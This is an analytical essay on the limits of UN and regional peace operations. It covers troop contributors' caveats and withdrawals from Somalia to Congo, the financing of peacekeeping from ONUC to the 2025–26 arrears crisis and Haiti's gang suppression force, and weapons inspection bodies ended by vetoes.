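The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) found other reasons for inaction. Missions believed they had too few troops, weapons and aircraft to fight. Soldiers feared a court martial or the loss of their allowances if they used too much force, but faced no penalty for doing nothing. A later OIOS study gave less support to the explanation that missions lacked resources. *Inspection of the performance of missions’ operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018) examined four of the five largest missions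 with mandates to protect civilians between March 2014 and July 2017. According to the International Peace Institute's *OIOS Factsheet* (2020), a mission's capability and its distance from an incident had little or no relationship to whether it responded, but knowing in advance where the threat was did make a difference.

The missions in the 2018 study reported some response to 62 per cent of incidents, but 64 per cent of those responses came after the violence. Peacekeepers therefore acted before or during the violence in about 22 per cent of incidents. This is close to the earlier 20 per cent, which may be a coincidence because the two studies counted different things, but the figures do not suggest a large improvement.

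OIOS did see one exception in 2013. After Resolution 2098 created the Brigade, the mission in Congo publicly threatened M23 and then attacked it. OIOS concluded that a clear mandate was the most important influence on whether a mission would use force. That conclusion was premature, since the Brigade later held back from attacking the FDLR even though the wording of its mandate was the same. Some people in MONUSCO interviewed in 2013 already saw the resolution as a smaller mandate inside a larger one, because the Council expected one brigade to attack while the others supported it.

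### The contributors' side of it

Governments that lend soldiers have a serious argument for keeping control of them. In *Ensuring the Relevance of the United Nations In Peacekeeping Operations*, Fernandez (2026), an Indian lieutenant general, complains that Asian and African countries carry out mandates they had little part in drafting, and compares their treatment to that of mercenaries. Sushma Swaraj, then India's foreign minister, made the same protest to the General Assembly in 2015, adding that the Security Council often changed mandates without consulting the countries whose troops were already in the field.

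According to Fernandez, the countries that pay for peacekeeping want troops to enforce Chapter VII mandates vigorously and missions to close early, while those that supply the troops are sometimes more comfortable arbitrating between the parties. Contributors told OIOS that the danger had already grown beyond what they were willing to accept. A government that could not limit or recall its soldiers might never send them, so some caveats are necessary to have a force at all.

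Fernandez wants contributors involved at every stage of planning. That would probably produce milder mandates, because many contributors dislike offensive operations, but the Council would at least know which operations they would accept. Even after consultation, a government's agreement to fight one enemy does not commit it to fighting another.

### Somalia, 1993 to 1995

UNOSOM II, the second UN Operation in Somalia, had coercive powers twenty years before the Brigade. Resolution 814 of 26 March 1993 allowed it, under Chapter VII, to seize weapons from unauthorised fighters and act against any faction that broke the ceasefire. In May it took over from the US-led coalition that had landed the previous December. According to UN Peacekeeping, the coalition had about 37,000 troops in roughly 40 per cent of the country. The UN planned to cover the whole country with 20,000 soldiers and 8,000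 logistics personnel.

The factions had promised to disarm, but General Mohamed Farah Aidid, who controlled the south of Mogadishu, would not cooperate. On 5 June militiamen apparently from his faction killed 25 Pakistani peacekeepers. The next day the Council confirmed that the UN could arrest those responsible. UN forces began attacking Aidid's weapons stores on 12 June and took the city's radio station from him. On 17 June the head of the mission called on him to surrender and told the force commander to detain him.

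The hunt for Aidid and his aides depended heavily on American units that were not under UN command. On 3 October US Rangers captured 24 suspects in south Mogadishu. In the battle that followed, militiamen shot down two US helicopters and killed 18 American soldiers. Television stations around the world showed a crowd abusing some of the bodies. President Bill Clinton sent tanks and more troops, and announced that US forces would leave by 31 March 1994. Belgium, France and Sweden had already said they would withdraw their contingents.

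A Council commission of inquiry later found that UNOSOM II's force commander had not effectively controlled several contingents, which kept consulting their own governments before obeying him. Loi's was the most public case. The UN was therefore trying to disarm a city with some units outside its command and others that followed its orders only when their governments agreed.

Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali wrote to 42 governments asking for troops or logistics support. In January 1994 he told the Council that his appeals for soldiers had received no positive replies. He had set out three options the previous November. Under the first, which he preferred, the force would still be able to disarm factions by force and would need an additional brigade. Under the second, disarmament would be voluntary and about 18,500 troops would shoot only in self-defence. The third required about 5,000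 troops to hold ports and airports. In January he recommended the second option because he lacked the people and money for the first.

In Resolution 897 of 4 February 1994, the UN Security Council (1994) told the force in Somalia to assist the Somali parties in their "cooperative efforts to achieve disarmament". That month, British Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the Council had reviewed the mandate in light of the decision by the United States and most European nations to withdraw most of their troops (Hansard, 1994).

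Offensive operations stopped before the legal authority for them ended in February 1994. Aidid's faction declared a ceasefire on 9 October 1993, and in November the UN suspended its attempts to arrest suspects in the June killings. By 17 January it had released the last detainees. The offensive had lasted less than four months, but the force stayed for thirteen months after February. In July 1994 it still had 18,790 troops, a large army by UN standards. That month a militia overran a small UN contingent at Belet Weyne, and the commander began pulling his troops into a few main towns. The last of them left Mogadishu on 2 March 1995, protected by ships and soldiers from seven countries.

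The loss of troops was not the mission's only problem. The campaign against Aidid was going badly before 3 October, and even Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali's preferred option no longer included systematic disarmament by force. The factions might have defeated a larger mission too. But he wanted to keep coercion available and gave it up because nobody would supply the soldiers. The remaining mission still guarded aid convoys and helped rebuild a police force, while Somalia's factions rearmed.

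Casualties alone do not predict which governments withdraw their troops. Pakistan lost more soldiers on 5 June than the United States did on 3 October, yet Pakistani troops were in the rearguard in March 1995. Tanzania likewise kept its battalion in Congo after the attack at Semuliki. Pakistan had reasons to stay that Washington lacked, perhaps including its standing as a leading peacekeeping nation. To judge which battalions he can rely on, a force commander needs to know which governments would withdraw after a day of heavy losses, and the mandate does not contain that information.

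### SAMIDRC, 2023 to 2025

Regional forces ought to have an advantage here, since their governments live with the consequences of a neighbour's war, but the force Congo brought in from the East African Community in 2022 lasted only until December 2023. Congo's government ended the arrangement because it wanted an ally against M23, while the contributors saw themselves as peacekeepers.

The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a bloc of sixteen states, sent the replacement that same month. The mission, SAMIDRC, was to help the Congolese army fight rebel groups, above all M23. *The illusion of protection* (Bauma and Miviri, 2025) puts its strength at more than 4,000. Its soldiers came from South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi, which had also supplied the Brigade's original battalions, so Congo was drawing on the same armies under a different organization and mandate.

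For several months SAMIDRC, which had been sent to fight M23, limited itself to defending Goma and could not stop the group's advance elsewhere. SADC extended the mission's mandate late in 2024, Reuters reported. M23 and Rwandan troops then attacked, and the January fighting killed 14 South Africans, three Malawians and one Tanzanian, according to Daily Maverick (2025), which counted soldiers from SAMIDRC and MONUSCO together. After Goma fell, SAMIDRC's troops were stuck in their bases, surrounded by M23.

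Malawi's president ordered his army to prepare to leave in early February. On 13 March, SADC leaders met virtually, ended the mandate and began a phased withdrawal. In a closing speech published by The Herald (2025), the chair called this a "bold decision" based on "well-considered factors" and reflection on the original mandate, but did not name the factors. Premium Times blames political divisions, limited resources and impossible mandates for the failure of both regional forces. For SAMIDRC, military defeat should come first on that list. By February it could no longer defend Goma or even leave without the other side's cooperation. Its convoys eventually drove out through Rwanda.

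SAMIDRC's mandate lasted about six weeks after its operations ended, while UNOSOM II continued for more than a year after it lost its coercive powers. This was partly because South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi sat in the summit that controlled SAMIDRC's mandate, so the governments that wanted their soldiers out could also close the mission. In Somalia, the Security Council could keep the mission going after the Americans left, as long as Pakistan, Bangladesh and others stayed under a less demanding mandate. Contributors to a regional force do not have their orders written by others, but fewer governments are available to keep the force going if some withdraw.

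### Would a permanent force be different?

Article 43 of the UN Charter was meant to solve this problem. Members would promise troops, facilities and rights of passage to the Security Council in advance, through agreements specifying numbers, types and readiness. The Military Staff Committee, which represents the five permanent members' chiefs of staff, reported on the principles in April 1947, having agreed on 25 of 41 draft articles. The Soviet Union wanted all five powers to contribute equal land, sea and air forces, while the others wanted contributions of comparable overall value, which would have let the United States and Britain provide more ships and aircraft. The five powers also disagreed about where to base the forces and how quickly to send them home afterwards. By mid-1948 the talks had stalled for good.

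Even if Article 43 had worked, national governments would have kept a say. Each would have had to ratify its own agreement, and Article 44 entitles a contributor that is not on the Council to take part in the Council's decisions about using that contributor's troops. This right is close to what Fernandez is asking for.

After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, Denmark led a more modest attempt, and in 1996 seven countries founded the Standby High Readiness Brigade (SHIRBRIG), with a small permanent headquarters near Copenhagen. Members kept their soldiers at home but trained them to common standards, and on paper a brigade of 4,000 to 5,000 could deploy within 30 days for up to six months. Each government decided case by case whether to take part. SHIRBRIG provided the headquarters and some of the troops that opened the UN mission between Ethiopia and Eritrea in 2000, commanded by Patrick Cammaert.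 The deployment went well, and the troops went home on schedule. Afterwards SHIRBRIG mostly supplied planners and staff officers, including for missions in Liberia and Sudan. Its members needed their soldiers for Afghanistan and for NATO and EU forces, and they dissolved it in 2009.

The European Union kept its units at higher readiness but used them less. From January 2007 it aimed to have two battlegroups of about 1,500 soldiers on call at any time, in six-month rotations, able to begin deploying within ten days of a decision. Deployment required a unanimous decision, and the countries on rotation paid most of the cost. In late 2008, with rebels near Goma, the UN asked the EU for a temporary force until its own reinforcements could arrive. A British battlegroup and a German-led one were on call, but neither was sent, because the British and German governments, among others, opposed the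 mission. The EU had still never deployed a battlegroup by 2025, when it declared operational a larger successor, the Rapid Deployment Capacity of up to 5,000 troops. It did send soldiers abroad, including to Chad in 2008 and the Central African Republic in 2014, but it assembled those forces from volunteers each time.

A more radical proposal would remove national contingents altogether. Brian Urquhart, a former head of UN peacekeeping, argued in the *New York Review of Books* in June 1993 for a volunteer force of about 5,000 light infantry, recruited directly by the UN, that could reach a crisis before it grew. In 2006 a group of scholars and former officials proposed a UN Emergency Peace Service of 12,000 to 18,000 soldiers, police and civilians. Its members would be UN employees, so its officers would have no national defence ministry to consult.

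A force of UN volunteers would deal with caveats better than any pledge from governments. But somebody would have to provide the military code, courts and prison that contributing states now provide for soldiers who commit crimes. Such a force might also make it too easy to use force. When soldiers in a national contingent are killed, their parliament asks what they died for, and the Council could send UN volunteers into danger with less fear of that question.

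Size is also a difficulty. Armies commonly assume they need three soldiers to keep one in the field, allowing for training and rest, so Urquhart's 5,000 soldiers could keep about 1,700 deployed. Keeping a force the size of the original Brigade in Congo would take more than 9,000. Most advocates therefore want a standing force to arrive first and hand over after some months. National governments would supply the replacement troops and attach their own caveats.

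| Problem | National units on standby | Force of individual recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Slow deployment | Faster, if governments release the units | Much faster |
| National caveats | Remain | Largely disappear |
| Contributors leaving mid-mission | Remains | Disappears until national troops take over |
| Council authorisation | Still needed, with the veto | Still needed, with the veto |
| Access to the host's territory | Still needed | Still needed |
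| Funds | Needed mainly on deployment | Needed every year, even when idle |

The earlier cases show how much the lower half of the table matters. China's veto would have ended the mission in Macedonia whoever employed the soldiers. In 1967, India and Yugoslavia could not have withdrawn contingents from a force of individual recruits, but Egyptian troops would still have taken over its posts. In Eritrea, a force recruited this way would still have run out of fuel.

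The case for having the UN recruit soldiers individually is strongest when the Council has agreed to act but the governments contributing troops have not. A UN-recruited brigade could have gone ahead against the FDLR in 2015 without asking Tanzania or South Africa, but it would still have had to find its way through the hills of eastern Congo without the Congolese army.

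## Money: how a force shrinks when members do not pay

A brigade of UN employees would need money for wages and fuel every month, just as a brigade lent by governments does. The UN first had serious trouble raising that money in Congo, half a century before the Force Intervention Brigade, when the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for a force that had begun to fight.

### Congo, 1960 to 1964

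Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within two weeks its army had mutinied, Belgian troops had intervened, and the copper-rich province of Katanga had declared its secession under Moïse Tshombe. On 14 July the Security Council agreed to send military help to the new government. The Soviet Union voted in favour and France abstained. The UN Operation in the Congo (ONUC) grew to almost 20,000 troops.

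At first ONUC's troops could fire only in self-defence. In February 1961, after news of the murder of Patrice Lumumba, the deposed prime minister, the Council allowed them to use force "in the last resort" to prevent civil war. In November it authorised force to detain and deport the foreign mercenaries fighting for Katanga. These powers made ONUC an enforcement force. It fought Tshombe's troops several times and ended the secession in January 1963.

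ONUC cost around $120 million a year, more than the UN's whole regular budget. The General Assembly divided the bill among the members, with discounts for poor countries. The Soviet Union refused to pay. It argued that only the Security Council could decide how to finance a military operation, and that Belgium, as the aggressor, should bear the cost. France argued that an Assembly vote could not oblige a state to pay for such an operation. Both governments also disliked what ONUC was doing. The Soviet Union blamed the UN's leadership for Lumumba's fall, and France had little sympathy with the campaign against Katanga.

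The UN covered much of the gap by borrowing. In December 1961 the Assembly authorised $200 million in bonds, repayable over 25 years, and the United States, the richest member, became the largest buyer. When ONUC began its decisive offensive a year later, two permanent members were still refusing to pay for the operation. ONUC could go ahead because the United States wanted Katanga back in Congo and was willing to cover part of what others withheld.

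### The Court's opinion and the vote nobody took

The Assembly also asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs of ONUC, and of the UN force in Egypt, were "expenses of the Organization". Under Article 17 of the Charter, members must pay these expenses in the shares the Assembly sets. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, its advisory opinion of 20 July 1962, the Court answered yes by nine votes to five.

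The majority found nothing in Article 17 that limited "expenses" to salaries and office costs. The Charter gives the Security Council "primary" responsibility for peace, which the majority took to mean that the Assembly has some responsibility too. Only the Council can order coercive action against a state, but ONUC had no authority to attack any state, so the Court did not count its fighting as enforcement under the Charter. The majority also presumed that spending was valid if it served one of the UN's stated purposes. The French and Soviet judges were among the five who dissented.

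An advisory opinion is not binding, but the Assembly accepted this one in December 1962 by 76 votes to 17. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member loses its vote in the Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two years, although the Assembly can excuse a member that is unable to pay. The Soviet Union passed that limit in 1964, and France was about to do the same.

The United States insisted on the penalty, and Soviet officials hinted that their country might leave the UN. When the Assembly met in December 1964, members avoided the question by doing almost all their business without voting, and they adjourned in February with little done. In August 1965 the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, said his government would no longer press for Article 19 to be enforced. He added that if other members could make exceptions to collective financial responsibility, the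 United States reserved the right to do the same.

By then the legal case for payment was about as strong as international law allows, resting on the Charter's text, a court opinion and a large majority in the Assembly. Yet most members would not risk losing the Soviet Union over a debt. They have been firmer with weaker states. Iran lost its vote in 2021 over a payment that it said American sanctions had blocked.

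The states that refused to pay had a better argument than the Court's opinion suggests. A government may approve a mission that later changes into a different one, as the Soviet Union did with ONUC. Because ONUC's mandate had no expiry date, the Soviet Union had no renewal to veto, and withholding money was one of the few ways left to object. A permanent member has less excuse for withholding money today, because most peacekeeping mandates come up for a vote every year.

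### How the money reaches a battalion

Members still pay for UN-commanded forces through assessed contributions. Each country's peacekeeping share is based on its capacity to pay, which depends mainly on its national income. Poorer countries get a discount, and the five permanent members of the Security Council make up the difference. The United States' share is therefore higher for the peacekeeping budget, at about 26 per cent, than for the regular budget, at 22 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* China's peacekeeping share is nearly 24 per cent, so the two countries are responsible for about half the peacekeeping budget.

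The UN pays contributing governments a flat monthly rate for each soldier, which the Assembly set at $1,448 in 2022, and reimburses them separately for vehicles, aircraft and other equipment. For a battalion of 850, the size of those in the original Brigade, the monthly rate comes to about $14.8 million a year. That may exceed what a poor country spends on the troops, but it covers only part of a rich country's costs.

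When the UN runs short of cash, it reimburses the countries that contribute troops and equipment late. By May 2026 it was up to date on payments for troops in active missions but nine months behind on equipment, according to *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization*, a UN record of a General Assembly budget committee meeting. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77, put the equipment debt at roughly $483 million and said it forced contributors to finance the operations themselves. Some of the poorer members were in effect making interest-free loans to cover for the richest. A defence ministry that hasn't been paid for the helicopters it provided last summer has little reason to send spare parts for them.

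### The crisis of 2025 and 2026

The National's *Global peacekeeper numbers at lowest point in 25 years* (2026), citing figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that missions were $2 billion short when the 2025–26 peacekeeping year began in July. That was more than a third of the $5.6 billion they had expected to raise. The United States alone owed $1.5 billion from earlier years, and its new bill added $1.3 billion. In August, President Donald Trump cancelled about $800 million that Congress had approved for peacekeeping, and his budget office proposed paying nothing in 2026, citing failures in Mali, Lebanon and Congo.

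That October, UN officials said they would send home about a quarter of the troops and police in 11 missions, or 13,000 to 14,000 people, with their equipment (TRT World's *UN to cut quarter of peacekeepers worldwide amid funding shortfall*). Washington had promised a partial payment of $680 million, but this did not resolve the shortfall.

| Unpaid peacekeeping dues | United States | China | All members |
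|---|---|---|---|
| End of April 2026 | $2.25 billion | $0.87 billion | $3.54 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $2.95 billion | about $0.65 billion (estimate) | $4.1 billion |

The April figures come from NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account*. The September figure for the United States comes from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, as reported in Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). Press Trust of India's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that India gave the later total in October and said two members, which it did not name, owed roughly 88 per cent of it. The estimate for China assumes that China was the second of the two.

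China told the budget committee in May that it had a record of paying in full and that payments must be made without conditions. It does usually pay in full, but often late, which can leave a mission without money for fuel when it needs it.

One older cause of the American debt is a 1994 law that caps the country's peacekeeping payments at 25 per cent of the total, below its assessed share of 26.15 per cent. Defense News' *Peacekeeping troop numbers fall to lowest in at least 25 years* (2026) gives a budget of $5.38 billion for 2025 to 2026, which makes the gap only about $62 million a year. The debt grew by $700 million in the five months between the two rows of the table, so most of the recent increase must come from bills that Washington has not paid at all.

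### From an unpaid bill to a cancelled patrol

The UN ordered a 15 per cent cut in peacekeeping spending for the year, but only after the first quarter had ended. To save that much in the remaining nine months, missions must spend 20 per cent less in each. If the savings begin only in January, once the first battalions have left, the monthly cut rises to 30 per cent. Missions also have to pay for flights home, and they must still feed and guard whoever stays. This helps explain why a 15 per cent cut in spending reduced their soldier numbers by about a quarter.

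A mission short of cash pays for rations and base generators first. Fuel and flying hours are easier to cut. UN medical standards aim to get a wounded soldier to surgery within two hours, so troops at a base that loses its helicopter should, in principle, patrol only within two hours' drive of a surgeon. Their commander may therefore cancel long patrols even though the base still has all its soldiers and ammunition. If troops have to leave as well, small outlying bases are the obvious ones to close, because each needs its own guards and supply convoys.

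At the May meeting, Singapore's delegate, speaking for South-East Asian governments, said the spending limits had "drastically affected" missions' ability to work safely and effectively. Guterres's 2026 review of peace operations also reported severe damage to missions' mandates, according to WAM. SIPRI counted 78,633 personnel across all international missions, including those outside the UN, at the end of 2025. That was 17 per cent fewer than a year earlier, a fall SIPRI attributed mainly to the UN's lack of money.

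One UN rule made the shortage worse. If a mission had a budget of $100 million but collected and spent only $80 million, the UN treated the missing $20 million as a saving and credited it to all members, including the debtors, against their next dues. Members then owed only $80 million towards the next $100 million budget, and if a fifth again went unpaid, the mission had $64 million. The debtors still owed the original $20 million, but nobody could say when they would pay it. The UN faced returning about $1.3 billion in such credits in 2027.

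The Assembly dropped the rule in June 2026, as Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reported. Guterres called the change critical for peacekeeping. It stops one year's shortage from cutting the next year's income, but it does not make members pay. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, objects that a smaller budget does not make them pay either. In July the Assembly approved $5.1 billion for the new peacekeeping year, and by autumn the arrears were higher than before.

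### Article 19 in 2026

Sixty years after Goldberg's announcement, Article 19 did lead the United States to pay part of its debt. In September 2026 Washington paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million towards peacekeeping. A UN spokesman said this removed the risk that the United States would lose its General Assembly vote in 2027 (UNN's *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN*, relaying Reuters). An American official had said in August that payments would depend on further UN reform.

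A member loses its General Assembly vote when its total arrears reach two years of dues, so a debtor can choose which debts to reduce. About an eighth of the money the United States paid in September went to peacekeeping. By a rough calculation from recent budgets, two years of American dues come to $4.3 billion, and the country still owed $4.26 billion at the end of that month. It had paid about as much as it needed to keep its vote. Even without that vote, it would have kept its veto in the Security Council.

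In December 2025 the United States voted with the rest of the Security Council to renew MONUSCO, the UN mission in Congo, although its own budget office had cited Congo months earlier as a reason to stop paying for peacekeeping. A unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that members will pay. Defenders of withholding argue that it pushes a wasteful organisation to reform, and the UN has cut its budgets. But a permanent member that thinks a mission has failed can veto its renewal. If it votes yes and then does not pay, the peacekeepers have the same orders but lose the aircraft they need to carry them out.

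ONUC survived when two permanent members refused to pay because a third helped cover the shortfall. In 2026, the two largest contributors were also the two largest debtors, and no other government has offered to cover a debt that size. The European Union's delegate told the budget committee that her members' "solidarity cannot substitute responsibility".

### Haiti's two forces

In Haiti the Security Council first tried to avoid assessed contributions almost entirely. In October 2023 it authorised the Kenyan-led Multinational Security Support mission to help the police fight the gangs that were taking over Port-au-Prince, the capital. The mission relied almost entirely on donations, according to Humayun's CNN report, *Foreign forces are headed to fight Haiti's gangs* (2026). It arrived in June 2024, late and short of equipment. It planned for 2,500 personnel but stayed at around 1,000, and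 the gangs kept up their attacks.

Donors had no legal obligation to fund the Kenyan-led mission, so governments that supported it in the Council could each leave the paying to others. A mission funded by mandatory contributions can at least plan around a budget, bill members and track what they owe. The Kenyan-led mission never reached its planned size.

The United States and Panama proposed a replacement, the Gang Suppression Force, which the Council authorised on 30 September 2025 with a planned strength of 5,500. Members' assessed dues fund a UN support office that provides the force with housing, medical care, food, fuel and aircraft (Associated Press' *First foreign troop in new gang suppression force lands in Haiti* (2026)). Salaries still depend at least partly on donations. The American arrears in assessed dues therefore threaten the force's supplies.

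Chad's first troops landed in Haiti around the start of April 2026. Associated Press reported that the force had pledges that month of more than 5,500 personnel and over $200 million, but that donors had paid only $59 million. *Fuerza contra pandillas afirma que ya opera en Haití para apoyar seguridad* (Diario Libre, 2026) reported a plan to have everyone in place by October. By late September about 1,500 had arrived, or 27 per cent.

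Money is probably only part of the reason. At the UN's standard rate, $59 million would pay 5,500 soldiers for about seven months. But donations also have to cover equipment and training, and a government that sends a battalion for a year wants to know who will pay for the rest of the year. Other preparations were delayed too. In April the force was still working out arrest and detention procedures with the Haitian police, and it did not sign an agreement with Haiti confirming its legal status until 27 July.

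The Council renewed the mandate on 29 September for six months, to 31 March 2027, by 12 votes to none. China, Russia and Pakistan abstained, as they had a year earlier. According to HaitiLibre's *Renewal of the GSF mandate and reactions at the Security Council*, China doubted that an outside force could solve what it saw as a crisis of governance. Russia recalled its earlier questions about the financing and complained that late deployment had delayed Haiti's elections. Pakistan hoped for sustainable funding. Haiti's ambassador, Pierre Ericq Pierre, welcomed the vote but warned that it was "not enough to take territory from the gangs", because someone had to hold it afterwards.

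A force at 27 per cent of its strength can hardly hold ground. Some jobs, such as running a headquarters and guarding the main base, need about the same number of people whatever the size of the force. If those jobs take 700 people and everyone else works in three shifts, a force of 5,500 can put 1,600 on the streets at any moment, while a force of 1,500 can put out about 270. The smaller force has 27 per cent of the people but 17 per cent of the patrols, in a metropolitan area of some three million. The figure of 700 is an assumption, and the UN support office may keep the real number lower, but the first soldiers to arrive always add less to patrols than later ones.

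Such a force can raid a hideout, escort a convoy or guard an airport. Infobae's *El Salvador refuerza su presencia en la ofensiva contra las bandas* (2026) reports that the force had 2,181 personnel by 23 November, about 40 per cent of its target. The day before, it carried out operations in three places at once. In Cité Soleil, a poor district of the capital, its soldiers stormed a gang's hideout and weapons store, then destroyed the building so the gang could not reuse it. A larger force might have left a platoon to hold the building instead.

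The UN delivered ten armoured vehicles for the force that week, and the Haitian police reported killing at least 54 suspected gang members in another part of the city. The Rio Times' *Haiti Gang Raids Widen Beyond Martissant* (2026) cautions that nearly all these results come from the forces' own accounts and that the police have not said which areas they retook. On 2 December the force raided Sarthe, north of the capital's airport. It detained 40 people and seized two guns, and one of its members was wounded. Gangs still held most of Port-au-Prince, and their violence had killed at least 4,217 people between January and September, according to UN figures in Diario Libre's *Un miembro de la fuerza multinacional herido y un pandillero muerto* (2026).

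The fastest reinforcement came from a single government. On 18 October gunmen ambushed four Salvadoran soldiers of the Gang Suppression Force on the edge of the capital, and the four disappeared. By the end of the month President Nayib Bukele had sent more than 2,000 Salvadoran troops to look for them, almost as many in two weeks as the force had gathered in nearly eight months. Infobae counts these troops separately from the force, and Bukele can withdraw them without asking the Council.

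## International inspection bodies after the major powers fall out

For fourteen years, a panel of experts told the Security Council how North Korea was evading UN sanctions. The panel had eight members when it closed, and it needed no troops and little money. Russia ended it in March 2024 by vetoing the renewal of its mandate.

Inspection bodies look for banned weapons or trade, report what they find, and refer violations to those who can punish them. In some ways they are easier to sustain than an enforcement force, since few inspectors are killed at work and parliaments rarely demand their withdrawal. But inspectors need a legal basis and access to the sites they inspect, and governments can take away both.

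### Two ways to found an inspection body

The Security Council can create an inspection body with one resolution, and under Chapter VII it does not need the inspected country's agreement. It can act within days and tailor the inspectors' powers to a single case. It often sets an end date for the body, which allows any permanent member to end the inspections by vetoing an extension.

Governments take years to negotiate and ratify a treaty in which each accepts inspections on its own territory. The treaty creates an organisation with its own budget, staff and governing board, which continues until its members dissolve it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Like the IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which began work in 1997, gives no member a veto.

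But a government can decline to join a treaty or leave it, as North Korea announced it was doing with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Neither organisation can impose sanctions that bind every state. It has to ask the Security Council for those, where any permanent member can veto them.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2007

After the US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons and supervise their destruction, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. Iraq could not freely sell its oil until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

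UNSCOM's mandate was open-ended, but Iraq obstructed its work from the start. In June 1991 soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were chasing lorries carrying uranium-enrichment equipment. That September Iraqi guards held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to return documents about the nuclear programme. UNSCOM still supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory.

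In the early 1990s, the UN Security Council supported the inspectors. France joined the United States and Britain in bombing Iraqi targets in January 1993, after Iraq had, among other things, stopped UNSCOM from using its own aircraft.

By 1997 the major powers no longer agreed about Iraq. France and Russia hoped to recover debts from Iraq and win oil contracts, and sanctions were causing severe hardship among civilians. In March the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq gave up its weapons. Since the United States could veto any decision to lift sanctions, Iraq's leaders had much less to gain by cooperating. On 23 October China, France and Russia abstained when the UN Security Council threatened to ban obstructive Iraqi officials from travelling. Six days later Iraq ordered the American inspectors out.

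Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad in February 1998 and negotiated access to eight presidential sites, on condition that diplomats accompanied the inspectors. Iraq suspended inspections again in August and ended all cooperation with UNSCOM at the end of October. It agreed to resume cooperation two weeks later under the threat of air strikes. On 15 December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. He withdrew his staff, and UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. The United States and Britain began four days of bombing on 16 December, while the Security Council was discussing his report.

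Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and much of its intelligence. This helped it find what Iraq was hiding, but it also gave those governments an opportunity to spy. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq's leadership. The reports came too late to have caused the collapse of inspections, although Iraq had made the same accusation for years. They did make it much harder for anyone on the Security Council to argue for sending UNSCOM back.

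The UN Security Council took a year to agree on a successor to UNSCOM, its earlier weapons inspection commission in Iraq, and China, France and Russia still abstained. The inspectors of the new UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) were UN employees, paid from Iraqi oil revenue. Iraq refused to admit them for almost three years, then agreed in September 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. In November the Council voted unanimously to let them enter any site without notice, including presidential palaces, and interview scientists in private.

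UNMOVIC, the UN inspection body for Iraq, carried out 731 inspections in less than four months. They covered 411 sites, including 88 that inspectors had not visited before. UNMOVIC had Iraq destroy about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and it found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its banned programmes. Its chairman, Hans Blix, wanted several more months for inspections. The United States and Britain invaded on 20 March 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation, and American search teams later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

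UNMOVIC did its job well under a threat that no UN body could have made by itself, but the government making the threat did not wait for the inspectors' results. The inspectors could not return to Iraq, but their mandate was open-ended, so staff in New York kept studying satellite images until the Security Council closed the commission in June 2007.

### Two investigations that Russia ended

In August 2015 the Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to establish who was using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war. Russia voted in favour, although it was the Syrian government's ally. OPCW fact-finders were already investigating whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but they had no authority to say who was responsible. The Mechanism's investigators blamed Syrian forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for a sulphur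 mustard attack, and in November 2016 the Council gave them another year.

On 4 April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. On 24 October, Russia vetoed a further renewal of the mandate of the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, which was investigating the attack. Two days later, the investigators delivered a report that held the Syrian government responsible. Russia vetoed two more drafts on 16 and 17 November. The Japanese draft vetoed on 17 November would have extended the mandate by only thirty days, and the mandate expired that night.

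The investigators stayed away from Khan Shaykhun for safety reasons. Russia objected to this and to their reliance on material from the government's opponents. These were reasons to improve the methods, and an extension would have allowed time to do so. Russia's rival draft would have kept the investigators at work but required them to reconsider their finding.

For fourteen years, the Security Council unanimously renewed the mandate of its expert panel on North Korea. The Council postponed the vote due on 22 March 2024 by six days to allow more negotiation, but Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) recorded no change in the text. On 28 March, thirteen members voted to renew the mandate, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution.

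The United Nations meeting record, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, contains two explanations for Russia's veto. The American delegate said the panel had begun the previous year to report on Russia's own violations. Several members said Russia was by then using North Korean munitions in Ukraine. The Russian delegate replied that the panel had become "a weapon" for the West and filled its reports with newspaper headlines and poor photographs. He also said the sanctions were no longer relevant and should not last forever. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to smashing a security camera to avoid being caught, and said Russia had asked for a one-year limit on the whole sanctions regime in exchange for renewing the panel.

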